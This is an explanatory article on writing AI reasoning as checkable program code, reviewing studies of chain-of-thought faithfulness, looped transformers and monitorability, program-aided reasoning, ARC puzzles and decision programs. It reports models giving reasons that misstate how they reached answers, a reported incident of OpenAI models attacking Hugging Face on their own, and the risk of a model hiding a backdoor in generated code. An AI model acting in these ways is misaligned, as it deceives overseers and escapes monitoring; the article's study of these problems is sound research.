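# Representing AI reasoning as executable, checkable program code

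## What it means to write an AI's reasoning as code

Writing an AI's reasoning as code means writing, in a programming language, the steps that lead from an input to an answer or decision, so that a computer can run them and people can test them. More often, the AI system or somebody who studies it explains the reasoning in prose. A sentence such as "the applicant's income was too low" leaves open what counts as low and whether anything else mattered, while a program must specify both before it can run.

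Most of today's AI systems are neural networks. A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using stored numbers called weights, and applies a simple fixed function to the results. A computer sets the weights during training by comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones on a huge number of examples and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model is a neural network trained this way on text. It produces text, including program code, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

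### Weights and written reasoning

A model's weights are in one sense a full explanation of what it does, since anyone who has them can repeat the calculation exactly. But the calculation involves billions of multiplications, and none of them is labelled with a concept such as "income" or "risk". Researchers have therefore built tools that translate the numbers inside a running network into words. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these tools on the ordinary behaviour of two language models. The team edited a prompt, sampled new responses and recorded whether the behaviour changed. A second AI system then predicted that result, either from the transcript alone or with help from one of the tools.

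None of the tools improved the predictions. One tool's output contained an explicit statement of the cause and its effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tool do help when researchers have deliberately trained a model to hide a quirk, but looking inside the network is still a poor guide to why a model makes an everyday decision.

The other candidate is the chain of thought, the text that a model writes before it answers. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares it to the working that people jot down for a hard maths problem. A network can do only limited calculation for each token, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input. Developers train models to do this at length by reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*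 (2026) describes this process for its models. The chain of thought can also help people investigate what a model did. After several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford told Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

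Sometimes, however, the notes misstate how the answer came about. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such cases without planting any trick in the prompt. They generated 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions that differ only in order (is X larger than Y, is Y larger than X) and threw out pairs where the same answer to both could be right. Fifteen models answered each question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met all of these conditions:

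- the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- the model leaned towards yes, or towards no, across that whole group of questions;
- the version with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against the lean.

One of the pairs concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned about hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 runs, this time reasoning that "south of" means little between continents.

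The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, and all but two of the models stayed below 7%. These rates are low, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the method catches only models that contradict themselves, so it misses a model that gives the same invented reason every time. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge a more innocent explanation, that a change of wording may bring up different facts. However, they also found traces of the bias in the network's internal activations before the written reasoning began, which is evidence against that explanation.

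Planted hints produce much larger figures. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints, such as a suggested answer, to 498 multiple-choice questions and tested 12 openly available reasoning models on them. When a hint changed the answer, each model acknowledged its influence in between 39.7% and 89.9% of cases. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

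### Recurrent depth

Written reasoning may also come to cover less of a model's calculation. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a news report of 1 September 2026, described a technique that improved the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, and would also lead it to reveal less of its "thinking". The technique is called recurrent depth, or looped transformer. A transformer is the network design behind most language models. An ordinary transformer sends its numbers through each layer once before producing a token, while a looped one sends them through some of the layers several times. Looping gets more calculation out of the same weights, which saves money, and the model may need fewer written steps to reach an answer.

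People disagree about how much this matters in Astra. Hashim notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the use of recurrence. Pachocki put the depth of Astra's computation (roughly, how much it can work out before it has to write something down) within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, objects that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a visible chain of thought, and that building a larger model would have the same effect. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that nobody intended this. Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. On 5 December, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought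 monitorability* (2026) still called Astra only "reportedly" a looped transformer.

The trend does not depend on the loops, however. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without written steps. It concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. OpenAI had already reported in the system card that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

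### Three arrangements

A model can write a tidy program after the fact as easily as a tidy paragraph, so asking for its reasons in Python instead of English does not ensure that those reasons produced its decision. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems built around code, usefully counts programs, tests and proof scripts as code, but not a model's internal reasoning. How much a program explains a decision therefore depends on how the program relates to whatever produces that decision. The program can work out one answer, replace the model, or describe a model that stays in use.

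A shop accepts a returned item if the item is faulty, or if it is unopened and comes back within 30 days.

A customer who bought something on 14 March asks on 9 April whether they can still return it. The shop's language model writes a line of code that subtracts one date from the other and compares the result with the 30-day limit. A computer runs the line and gets 26 days, so the answer is yes. Anyone who inspects the code can see exactly how it produced that answer, provided the shop passes on the program's result instead of a reply the model writes itself. The code doesn't show why the model chose those two dates or what it will write for the next customer. Young describes this kind of translation into code as faithful by construction, and adds that it does not extend to open-ended questions that can't feasibly be translated.

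The shop could also stop consulting the model about returns and run this for every parcel:

```python
def accept_return(days, opened, faulty):
    return faulty or (days <= 30 and not opened)
```

A decision program makes decisions itself, with no model involved. When it picks a sequence of actions in an environment, such as a game or a robot's surroundings, researchers call it a programmatic policy. A more ambitious proposal is to have language models write whole transparent AI systems this way. Inspecting a decision program shows how every decision follows from the inputs, because the program is the system that acts. This is true whether a person or a language model wrote it. The inputs themselves can still be in doubt. If a decision depends on whether a parcel counts as opened, somebody has to judge that, and if a language model does so by reading the customer's email, a neural network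 is again making part of the decision.

Now suppose that the shop keeps using its language model to read the emails and decide, and an analyst wants to know what rule the model follows. The analyst studies past decisions, writes the same two-line function, and finds that it matches the model on 970 of 1,000 new emails. The function is now a surrogate program, one that reproduces the outputs of another model that stays in use. It shows what the analyst thinks the model does, which you can check only by comparing it with the model. The 30 mismatches may matter most, because they could reveal behavior the function leaves out, such as accepting late returns from customers who threaten a bad review.

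### Executable, checkable, regenerated

A program is executable if a computer can carry out its steps from input to output without a person interpreting them. It is checkable if some procedure can determine whether it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. "Be fair to customers" is too vague to be a specification, but "Accept every faulty item" is precise enough, and a reader can confirm from the code above that the function meets it. A program that meets its specification may still be bad, because the specification can be wrong or incomplete.

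Writing programs by hand is slow, and computer scientists have long worked on program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification or reproduces given examples. Today coding agents do most of this work. These are language models that write code, run it, read the results and revise it over many steps.

Because agents can write code quickly, regeneration is also practical, meaning that an agent can rewrite or revise the program after the data, the task or the model changes. If the shop extends its deadline to 60 days for Christmas, an agent can rewrite the function in moments. Somebody must also update the specification, or the old tests will reject the correct new program. A surrogate program can go out of date even if the shop's rules stay the same, because when the supplier of the language model releases a new version, the old surrogate describes a model the shop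 no longer uses.

### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the system it explains, whether or not it is pleasant to read. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate faithfulness from the other qualities they want in an explanation, and to grade it on a scale rather than as pass or fail.

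A program can be graded on its behavioural faithfulness and its mechanistic faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness is how closely the program's outputs match the model's. It is usually measured by the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which the program and the model give the same output, counting only inputs that were not used to write the program. The analyst's function matches the model on 970 of 1,000 inputs, an agreement rate of 97%. Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely the program's steps match the computation inside the model.

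A program can match a model's outputs perfectly and still compute them differently. For example, one program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop, while another computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Their outputs are equal for every *n*, but their steps have almost nothing in common. This difference is harmless for sums but might matter in the shop. Suppose that every order older than 30 days has a number beginning with A, and that the model uses the letter and ignores the date. The analyst's function could then agree with the model on every test email. If the shop later changed its numbering, the function would still apply the 30-day rule, but the model's answers would no longer follow it.

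An analyst who suspects this can change the order number, leave the rest of the email alone and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues work this way. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 responses. With the parameters renamed `a` and `b`, it made the error in 1 of 30. This is good evidence that the names caused the mistake, but it is evidence about behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues make no claim about the internal computation. Arcuschin and colleagues use "behavioural faithfulness" in a related sense, for consistency between a model's written reasoning and its answers. They treat it as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the model's internal computation.

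Evidence about how a network computes its output has to come from the network itself. One method is decompilation, which translates a trained network's weights into a readable program. The program is sometimes written in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can compute. Another method is causal replacement, in which researchers replace part of the network with a program and measure how the network's behaviour changes.

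### Choosing an arrangement

The choice depends on how many answers someone needs, whether the existing model has to stay, and how much of that model they can access. A decision program that performs well enough has a large advantage over a surrogate because it replaces the model, so nobody has to check whether it represents the model faithfully.

| Need | Access | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| One answer that a calculation can settle | A language model to write the code and a computer to run it | A program for that question alone |
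| Many similar decisions with inputs that someone can list | A specification, or past cases with known right answers | A decision program |
| An account of a model that stays in use | Queries only | A surrogate program, tested by its agreement rate and by edited inputs; the mechanism stays open |
| An account of a model that stays in use | Queries and weights | A surrogate program, tested also by decompilation or causal replacement |

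## Solving one problem by writing and running a program

A language model can answer a question by translating it into a program that other software runs to compute the answer. That software is usually an interpreter, which runs the program line by line. For questions about what follows from a set of facts and rules, it may be a logic solver, which searches for valid conclusions.

### A worked problem

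*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a school problem. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. How many loaves does it have left?

In the paper's illustration, a model that answers in prose adds 93 and 39 to get 132, then calculates 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the returned loaves go back on the bakery's shelf, so the model should have added the 6 instead of subtracting it, which gives 74.

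The program below solves the problem correctly. The interpreter ignores anything after a `#`, and the notes there show the result of each calculation.

```python
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39               # 132
returned = 6
unsold = baked - sold        # 68
answer = unsold + returned   # 74
```

If the plus sign in the last line were a minus sign, the program would still run, and it would give 62. It would correctly solve a different problem, in which the grocery store buys 6 more loaves instead of returning them. The interpreter can't detect this mistake because it receives only the code, not the question. It would stop with an error message if the model had misspelled `returned`, but the minus sign is valid Python.

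A person who knows the question can detect the mistake. The program makes this easier because they only need to compare five short lines with the story about the bread, without redoing the arithmetic.

### From PAL to coding agents

Program-Aided Language Models (PAL) gave Codex, an OpenAI model built for writing code, a few examples before each new question. Each example paired a question with a program that solves it but left out the final answer, so the model learned to write only a program. An interpreter then ran the program once.

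On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, Codex got 65.6% right with a written chain of thought and 72.0% with programs. Half the numbers in GSM8K are between 0 and 8, so researchers made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. The score fell to 23.1% for written reasoning and 61.2% for programs. They also compared the written reasoning for 25 questions before and after the change and found it nearly identical in 16, which suggests that the model mostly kept the right plan but got the arithmetic wrong.

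Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) published much the same idea in the same month, in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They point out that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting through 50 additions without a mistake, whereas a program can express all 50 as a short loop. Across seven sets of questions, programs raised Codex's average score from 56.7% to 68.9%. The gains were largest on questions about company accounts, where the figures often run into the millions. On one such set, FinQA, the score rose from 40.4% to 64.5%.

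When Chen and colleagues used a calculator to correct the arithmetic in Codex's written reasoning, its GSM8K score rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% when Codex wrote programs. They attribute the small gain to the rigid way the calculator's results were put back into the text.

In 2023, Qing Lyu and colleagues shifted the focus from accuracy to explanation in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their model translates a question into whichever formal language suits it, such as Python for arithmetic or a planning language for a robot's tasks, and a matching solver then works out the answer. The translated steps are called "faithful" because the solver derives the answer from them alone. The term doesn't cover the link between the question and the steps.

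Chain of Code, also from 2023, deals with questions that ordinary code can't settle. Suppose a shop wants to count the rude emails it received last week. A program can loop over the emails and keep a tally, but Python has no built-in function `is_rude(email)`. In Chain of Code, the language model simulates such a line by predicting what it would return, and the interpreter runs the rest. This makes the method much more widely useful, but less of the reasoning can be checked. The tally is exact, but a neural network judges whether each email is rude, and the code doesn't show how it reached that judgment.

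In their 2026 survey, Fu and colleagues describe the work that followed. Some researchers replaced Python with logic solvers or languages for writing formal proofs that a computer can check. Others let the model revise its code after each run, as today's coding agents do. Developers also began training models on the results of running code, for instance by rewarding them for writing programs that pass tests. The survey also cites CodeAdapt, a system that lets ordinary language models run code, as evidence that these models can outperform ones specially trained for reasoning.

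Writing programs helps better models less on easy arithmetic problems. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 already scored 92.0% on GSM8K with written reasoning, compared with 97.2% with programs. On FinQA, programs still raised its score from 58.2% to 74.0%.

### What goes wrong when the arithmetic is right

PAL missed 28% of the GSM8K questions. Since the interpreter does the arithmetic correctly, the programs must have been wrong, apart from any errors in the answer key. Gao and colleagues don't break the wrong answers down by cause, so we don't know what share came from misreading the question. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 61.2% on the harder version, which is odd because Python handles seven-digit numbers as easily as small ones. Perhaps the unusual quantities led the model to write different programs, or made some of the questions nonsensical.

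Some of these errors are slips that a vote among programs can correct. Taking the most common result from 40 Codex programs per question raised the GSM8K score to 80.4%. The most common result was still wrong on almost a fifth of the questions, so agreement among many programs doesn't prove that they answer the right question. The same kind of vote raised written reasoning to 78.0%, leaving programs only 2.4 points ahead.

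A loop that runs and revises the code doesn't necessarily help either. It catches programs that crash, but the bakery program with the minus sign runs without an error and returns a plausible number of loaves. To reject 62, the system needs other information about what the question means. Fu and colleagues exclude human intent from what they count as code, and the bakery example shows why, since the program doesn't contain what the person wanted to know.

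The model may also do part of the work after the program has finished. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, two trains set off towards each other at 11 a.m., and the program calculates that they meet after 2.05 hours. The multiple-choice options are clock times, so the model reasons in words from 2.05 hours to 1:03 p.m. Running the program guarantees the 2.05 but not this last step, where the model could make a mistake as it could in any prose reasoning.

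More often, the model makes the important decision before the program starts. In one of the examples that Gao and colleagues gave Codex, the problem is to count the vegetables in a list that includes potatoes, onions, tables and fridges. The program begins by listing only the vegetables and their quantities: two potatoes, two onions, and one each of three others. It then adds the five numbers and gets 7.

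The addition is trivial. It is harder for a computer to classify a cabbage as a vegetable and a fridge as something else, and whoever wrote the table had already done that. The table is useful because it shows how the items were sorted, but it doesn't show why they were sorted that way.

This matters more when a model has a bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, leans towards no when asked whether one place is further south than another. If it had to write a program instead, the program would probably compare two latitudes, and would do so correctly. But the model would still have to supply the latitudes, and the same bias could affect the numbers it chose. The program would then give a wrong answer with a clear, reproducible justification.

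A program can leave the reasoning out of its code. When Chen and colleagues asked a model for programs without showing it any examples, the model sometimes wrote its reasoning in the comments, which the interpreter ignores. They discouraged this by making the `#` character less likely to appear. If the comments contain all the working and the last line just sets the answer to 74, running the program only returns the number the model already wrote.

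Running a program therefore establishes how its result was produced. Someone still has to compare the program with the question to find out whether the translation was right, and study the model to find out why it wrote that program.

### Recovering an answer without the question

Models write most of their explanations in ordinary language, which no interpreter can run. Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, proposes testing such explanations as if they were programs. Yang defines an executable explanation as a structured list of steps, each giving an operation, its variables and a brief description. The steps must not reveal intermediate results or the final answer. The explanation counts as trustworthy if an independent executor can work out the correct answer from the steps alone, without seeing the problem.

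For the bakery, the steps might be to start with 200 loaves, subtract 93 and 39, and add the 6 returned loaves. If the model left out the returned loaves, the executor could not detect the omission.

In the executor, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, interprets the steps, and conventional software, such as an arithmetic solver, carries out the operations. This division is meant to stop the model from filling gaps with its own knowledge, though Yang acknowledges that the test is only as reliable as the model. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the explanations in the main experiment. The executor was independent in that it wasn't given the question, but it may well have had the same tendencies as the model that wrote the explanations.

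The experiment used four prompt styles and 200 questions from each of six benchmarks. The table shows how often the executor recovered an answer that the model had originally got right, averaged over the four styles.

| Benchmark | Kind of question | Correct answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 98.1% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 95.4% |
| CRUXEval | Predicting what a piece of code does | 94.9% |
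| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 85.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 68.2% |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 38.5% |

The style of prompt greatly affected how many of the model's correct answers the executor could recover. On BBH, accuracy was similar for ordinary chain of thought (71.5%) and Plan-and-Solve (70.0%), which has the model draw up a plan first. But the executor failed to recover 4.2% of the correct answers from chain of thought, compared with 54.3% of those from Plan-and-Solve.

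Yang calls these cases hidden failures and treats a lower rate as a sign of more faithful reasoning. But the test measures whether the steps are sufficient, not whether they are faithful. A model may answer a HotpotQA question by recalling when a film came out and then leave the date out of its steps. The explanation is incomplete, but the steps it includes may be true. Conversely, a model that guesses 74 and then invents a correct calculation to justify it passes the test.

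The opposite mismatch, where the executor gets the right answer from steps written by a model that got it wrong, is better evidence about faithfulness. If the executor followed the steps properly, the model's answer did not follow from its own explanation. In a second experiment, with seven models, this mismatch occurred for 24.6% of GPT-4.1-nano's wrong answers on BBH. The figure was below 5% for most combinations of model and benchmark.

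The test also requires knowing the correct answer in advance. Given the bakery steps with the wrong sign, the executor would calculate 62, just as Python does, and Yang's method would reject the explanation only because the answer was already known to be 74. The method can therefore be used to audit a model on questions with known answers, but it can't verify the answer to a new one.

### Puzzles that come with examples

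Some problems come with examples that can be used to check a proposed solution. In 1970 Mikhail Bongard published visual puzzles that each show six drawings with some property and six that lack it or have a contrasting one. The solver has to say what separates the two groups, for example that the shapes on one side have smooth borders. A program that captures the rule must sort the drawings correctly, so a computer can reject many bad programs before anyone relies on them.

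In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) used these puzzles to compare programs with written reasoning. They gave a model the correct rule and five drawings from each side, and had it classify the remaining pair. The model either reasoned in words or wrote a Python function that takes a drawing and returns a label. A rule such as "elongated" has no obvious numerical cutoff, so the model could leave the cutoff unset. A search procedure then took 15 steps to find the value that best fitted the ten example drawings.

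Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same overall with words (83.5%) as with programs (82.1%), but the two methods did well on different puzzles. Programs were better for spatial relations (79.2% against 74.4%) and for judging whether things are the same (89.3% against 84.5%). Words were better for concepts, size and especially number (87.8% against 75.6%).

Programs lose at number even though computers count very well. As with the vegetables, the difficult judgement is what to count, and it comes before the arithmetic. Langenfeld and colleagues explain that many of these puzzles require the solver to divide each drawing into parts in its own way.

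GPT-4o, the weaker programmer of the two models, gained less from code. It scored lower writing programs than reasoning in words in all five categories. Both models are old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the comparison suggests that the value of programs depends on how well the model writes them.

The team also combined the two methods in a system that used a program if the program labelled at least nine of the ten example drawings correctly, and otherwise used words. This raised Claude's score to 86.5%. When the system also had to come up with the rules, it solved 51 of 99 puzzles, compared with 44 for Claude alone and 47 for the average person in an earlier study. The five best people in that study averaged about 63.

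On number puzzles, however, the combined system scored 83.3%, worse than words alone. Presumably some programs fitted the examples but mislabelled the new drawings. The scores for single categories are rather erratic, so this is weak evidence. The problem is still a general one, because ten drawings rule out many wrong programs but not all of them.

The same is true of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how a system from Poetiq had GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, ran it, checked the result and fixed any errors. The system then combined several independent runs.

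Systems of this kind now solve most of the puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In that system, several coding agents write and test programs separately, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than to any single component, so it does not show how much the programs contributed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private test, up from about 24% a year earlier.

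Such a rule can also be written in English. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes replacing Python programs with English instructions. The model Grok-4 wrote 30 candidate instructions for each puzzle, and if none worked perfectly, the system revised the best ones. This method got the top score at the time. English can describe shapes that are awkward to define in code, but a language model has to carry out the instructions, so the answer is no longer guaranteed to follow from the rule.

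AlexNot, by contrast, uses no neural network. Case and Danger built it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* to see how far a search through programs can get without one. It looks for programs that compress the examples, meaning short programs that reproduce the grids with few errors. Its evolutionary search varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Pattern-matchers based on simple notions such as movement and counting guide the search.

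AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger call this "on par" with the top three entries of 2025. According to ARC Prize, the competition's organiser, those entries scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% at $0.20 per puzzle, so AlexNot matches only the third. The comparison is also loose, because the 2025 entries were tested on a private set of puzzles. Still, AlexNot was more than 5,000 times cheaper per puzzle. Combined with the 2025 winner, a neural system, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

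These scores are far below those of the 2026 coding agents. But anyone can check why AlexNot chose one program over another by recalculating its score for error and length. The programs that Frieder's agents write don't show why the agents chose them, because the reasons lie in a neural network with 176 billion weights.

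## Replacing a model's judgement with a decision program

Joar Skalse's *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* (2023) proposes a way for people to rely more on checking an AI's work and less on trusting the AI. People can trust a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician because they can check its steps, but unless they play chess well, they have to trust the player who chose a move. Much of what people want from AI is like the chess move, since nobody is able or willing to check every output.

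Skalse lists three existing ways to trust an AI's output: checking the output, studying and testing the network, and relying on its training. The proposal adds a fourth, in which a network that nobody understands writes a program that people can understand, and the program produces the output. If people can check the program, they don't need to know why the network wrote it.

Suppose a language model gives medical advice and must never recommend homeopathy. Developers can train it not to and then try to trick it into doing so. They can become fairly sure that it won't, but not certain, because they can't try every possible message. If the model instead writes an expert system, a program that applies explicit medical rules, people can find every line that produces a recommendation and perhaps prove that no input leads to homeopathy. Skalse thought that GPT-4 could already write a decent expert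 system for this.

As with the shop's returns, the proof would cover only what is in the specification, and a language model might still have to turn the patient's words into inputs.

### Objections and mixed programs

Skalse doesn't know whether a readable program could do a job as complex as running a company. But Skalse argues that if no such program can exist, nobody will fully interpret a network that does the job either. A complete and understandable account of how the network runs the company would itself be a readable procedure for running a company.

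One commenter on the post thought that both might be impossible, because every known example of general intelligence is a brain or a neural network, and its workings may be too messy for anyone to understand in detail. The commenter added that a system that could write a readable equivalent would probably need general intelligence already. Skalse accepted this last point, because the aim is to get trustworthy systems out of powerful AI, not to avoid building it, and replied that messiness would defeat interpretability too. That is a fair answer to people relying on interpretability, but it doesn't show that either approach will work.

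Another commenter expected accumulated rules to fail on unusual cases. A small network trained on GPT-4's answers, for example, would probably be more robust at judging the sentiment of a text, and readable rules would only help people understand failures after they happened. Skalse had no counterexample, but thought the main problem with expert systems was the labour of building them. IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team four years. Many language models working in parallel could do far more programming than that in a weekend.

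The network might also hide a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour) in the program. Skalse conceded that developers must be able to get code without backdoors they can't detect, but argued that this should be much easier than making an independent AI agent safe, because writing software is a limited task that requires no lasting goals. That argument was more convincing in 2023, before coding agents worked on large programs for long periods. The program's length also matters, because people can search a page of rules for a backdoor much more reliably than a whole software library.

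Chess illustrates why a fully readable program may not be good enough. A strong program may have to favour some odd feature of a position just because positions with that feature tend to win. One commenter therefore suggested mixed programs, in which ordinary code searches through the possible moves and a network only scores the positions. Language models could also write a thousand functions that detect features, such as whether White still has both bishops. The results would go into a smaller network, which would leave less to interpret.

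Skalse agreed that some opaque parts may be necessary, and didn't mind rules that only work on average, as long as people understand what they do. For example, solving a maze from the end is often a good idea, and people can follow that advice without knowing why it works.

The same commenter argued that writing a new program is no harder than interpreting an old network. Anyone who can explain the network can offer it as the "new program", along with the explanation. Writing one from scratch may be much easier, because the author can choose a readable design. The argument is sound, but the new program is as useful as an interpreted network only if it can replace the old one. If a bank keeps using its old network to judge loan applications, customers it turns down can't learn why from an explanation of a different program.

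### Rules for choosing founders

Venture capital investors choose which start-up founders to back and often have to justify the choice to their partners. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write Python rules for this decision. They used VCBench, a set of 4,500 anonymised founder profiles. About 9% of the founders succeeded, meaning their company went public, was bought or raised more than $500 million.

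Some earlier systems had a language model answer every question about every founder. With 30 questions, that makes 135,000 answers, and the model may answer the same question differently the next time. But the profiles are structured records of degrees, jobs and earlier companies, so ordinary code can look up the answers. Mahesh and colleagues needed only one call to the model per round. They gave it the record format, eight sample rules and 120 founders, half of them successful, and it wrote 30 rules. One of them, in simplified form, checks for a top-50 university and an earlier company that went public or was sold:

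```python
def elite_school_and_exit(founder):
    top_school = any(rank <= 50 for rank in founder.university_ranks)
    return top_school and founder.past_exits > 0
```

Software then ran every rule on all the founders and was meant to keep a rule only if it met these conditions:

- founders who match the rule succeed more often than average;
- a statistical test finds less than a 5% probability of such a result by chance;
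- the rule matches between 1% and 50% of founders.

In the first round, 19 of the 30 rules passed the significance test. A logistic regression added up a learned weight for each rule a founder matched and compared the total with a threshold. Before the second round, the software looked for groups of founders who matched similar rules but had different outcomes. GPT-5.2 then wrote 30 more rules to tell these founders apart.

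In the table, precision is the share of chosen founders who succeeded, and recall is the share of successful founders whom the method chose. F0.5 combines the two and gives precision more weight.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program after round 1 | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.7% |
| Program after round 2 | 37.5% | 16.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o judging each founder | 30.0% | 16.3% | 25.7% |
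| o3 judging each founder | 43.2% | 7.4% | 21.5% |
| Leading venture capital firms | 23.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% |

Mahesh and colleagues conclude that the final program outperforms GPT-4o, although its reported F0.5 is slightly lower. The figures seem inconsistent, because if two methods have the same recall, the one with higher precision must have the higher F0.5. The usual formula gives the final program an F0.5 of about 29.8%. Averaging over several test groups may explain part of the discrepancy.

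The choice of rules is a bigger problem. The software filtered them on all 4,500 founders, so the founders in each test had already been used to select the rules. Four of the five strongest second-round rules also match fewer than 1% of founders, which should have disqualified them. The strongest, about experience in cybersecurity, matches 0.38% of founders and has a success rate 6.54 times the average. That is about 10 successes among 17 people, so the rule may well fail on new founders.

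A reader can discover all this because the rules are explicit. An investor who thinks 17 people are too few can delete the cybersecurity rule and rerun the program in seconds, which isn't possible with GPT-4o's judgements.

### Finding an exact rule from 200 examples

Nobody knows the true rule for founder success, if there is one, so it's hard to tell how close the program came. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, used tasks that have an exact answer. ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the candidate with the fewest errors on the data. Their method, LLM-PV, works as follows:

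1. A language model sees 100 labelled examples and writes up to five programs that might have produced the labels.
2. Software discards duplicates and programs that fail to run.
3. Software runs the remaining programs on another 100 labelled examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

The model never learns the results of the third step. Singhal and colleagues then tested the chosen program on 10,000 new examples.

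In theory, anyone can learn a short program from few examples by trying all programs in order of length and keeping the first that fits. If the right program has *L* characters from an alphabet of *A* symbols, and there are *m* examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate of the chosen program is at most

(*L* ln *A* + ln(2*L*²/δ)) / *m*.

For a program of 100 characters from an alphabet of 128 symbols, 10,000 examples guarantee an error rate of about 5% or less with 95% confidence. But searching through every possible program takes far too long, since there are already about 10²¹ strings of ten characters.

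LLM-PV replaces the search with a few educated guesses. Five guesses have a 97.5% chance of including a correct program only if each is correct slightly more than half the time. Checking them is comparatively easy, because a program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has only about a 0.6% chance of getting 100 random examples right.

One of the tasks was to tell whether a 100-digit number is prime. All the non-prime numbers ended in 1, 3, 7 or 9, as large primes do, so the last digit didn't help. In one logged run, GPT-5-Thinking first tried simple rules about odd and even numbers and sums of digits, which failed. It then tried rules based on remainders after division, which fitted the training examples well and suggested that the labels depended on divisibility. Finally, it wrote a Miller–Rabin test, a standard method that can identify a non-prime number without finding its factors, and the results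 matched every label.

The examples alone could hardly have led anyone to the Miller–Rabin primality test. The model recognised the primes and recalled the algorithm from training. When the label instead depended on whether the number plus 47 was prime, accuracy fell to 80.6%.

The table gives accuracy on six of the 13 tasks, where guessing scores 50%. The standard methods are four conventional learning algorithms and TabPFN, a neural network for tables. "Direct answers" means that GPT-5-Thinking received all 200 examples and labelled new inputs itself. "Tools" means that it could run code while working.

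| Task | Best standard method | Direct answers, with tools | LLM-PV, no tools | LLM-PV, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number prime? | 61.8% | 62% | 52.9% | 100% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 65.4% | 56% | 64.0% | 80.6% |
| Does the text read the same backwards? | 87.1% | 91% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Do the brackets match? | 51.9% | 59% | 79.9% | 100% |
| Is the number of 1s in ten hidden positions odd? | 54.0% | 79% | 50.4% | 100% |
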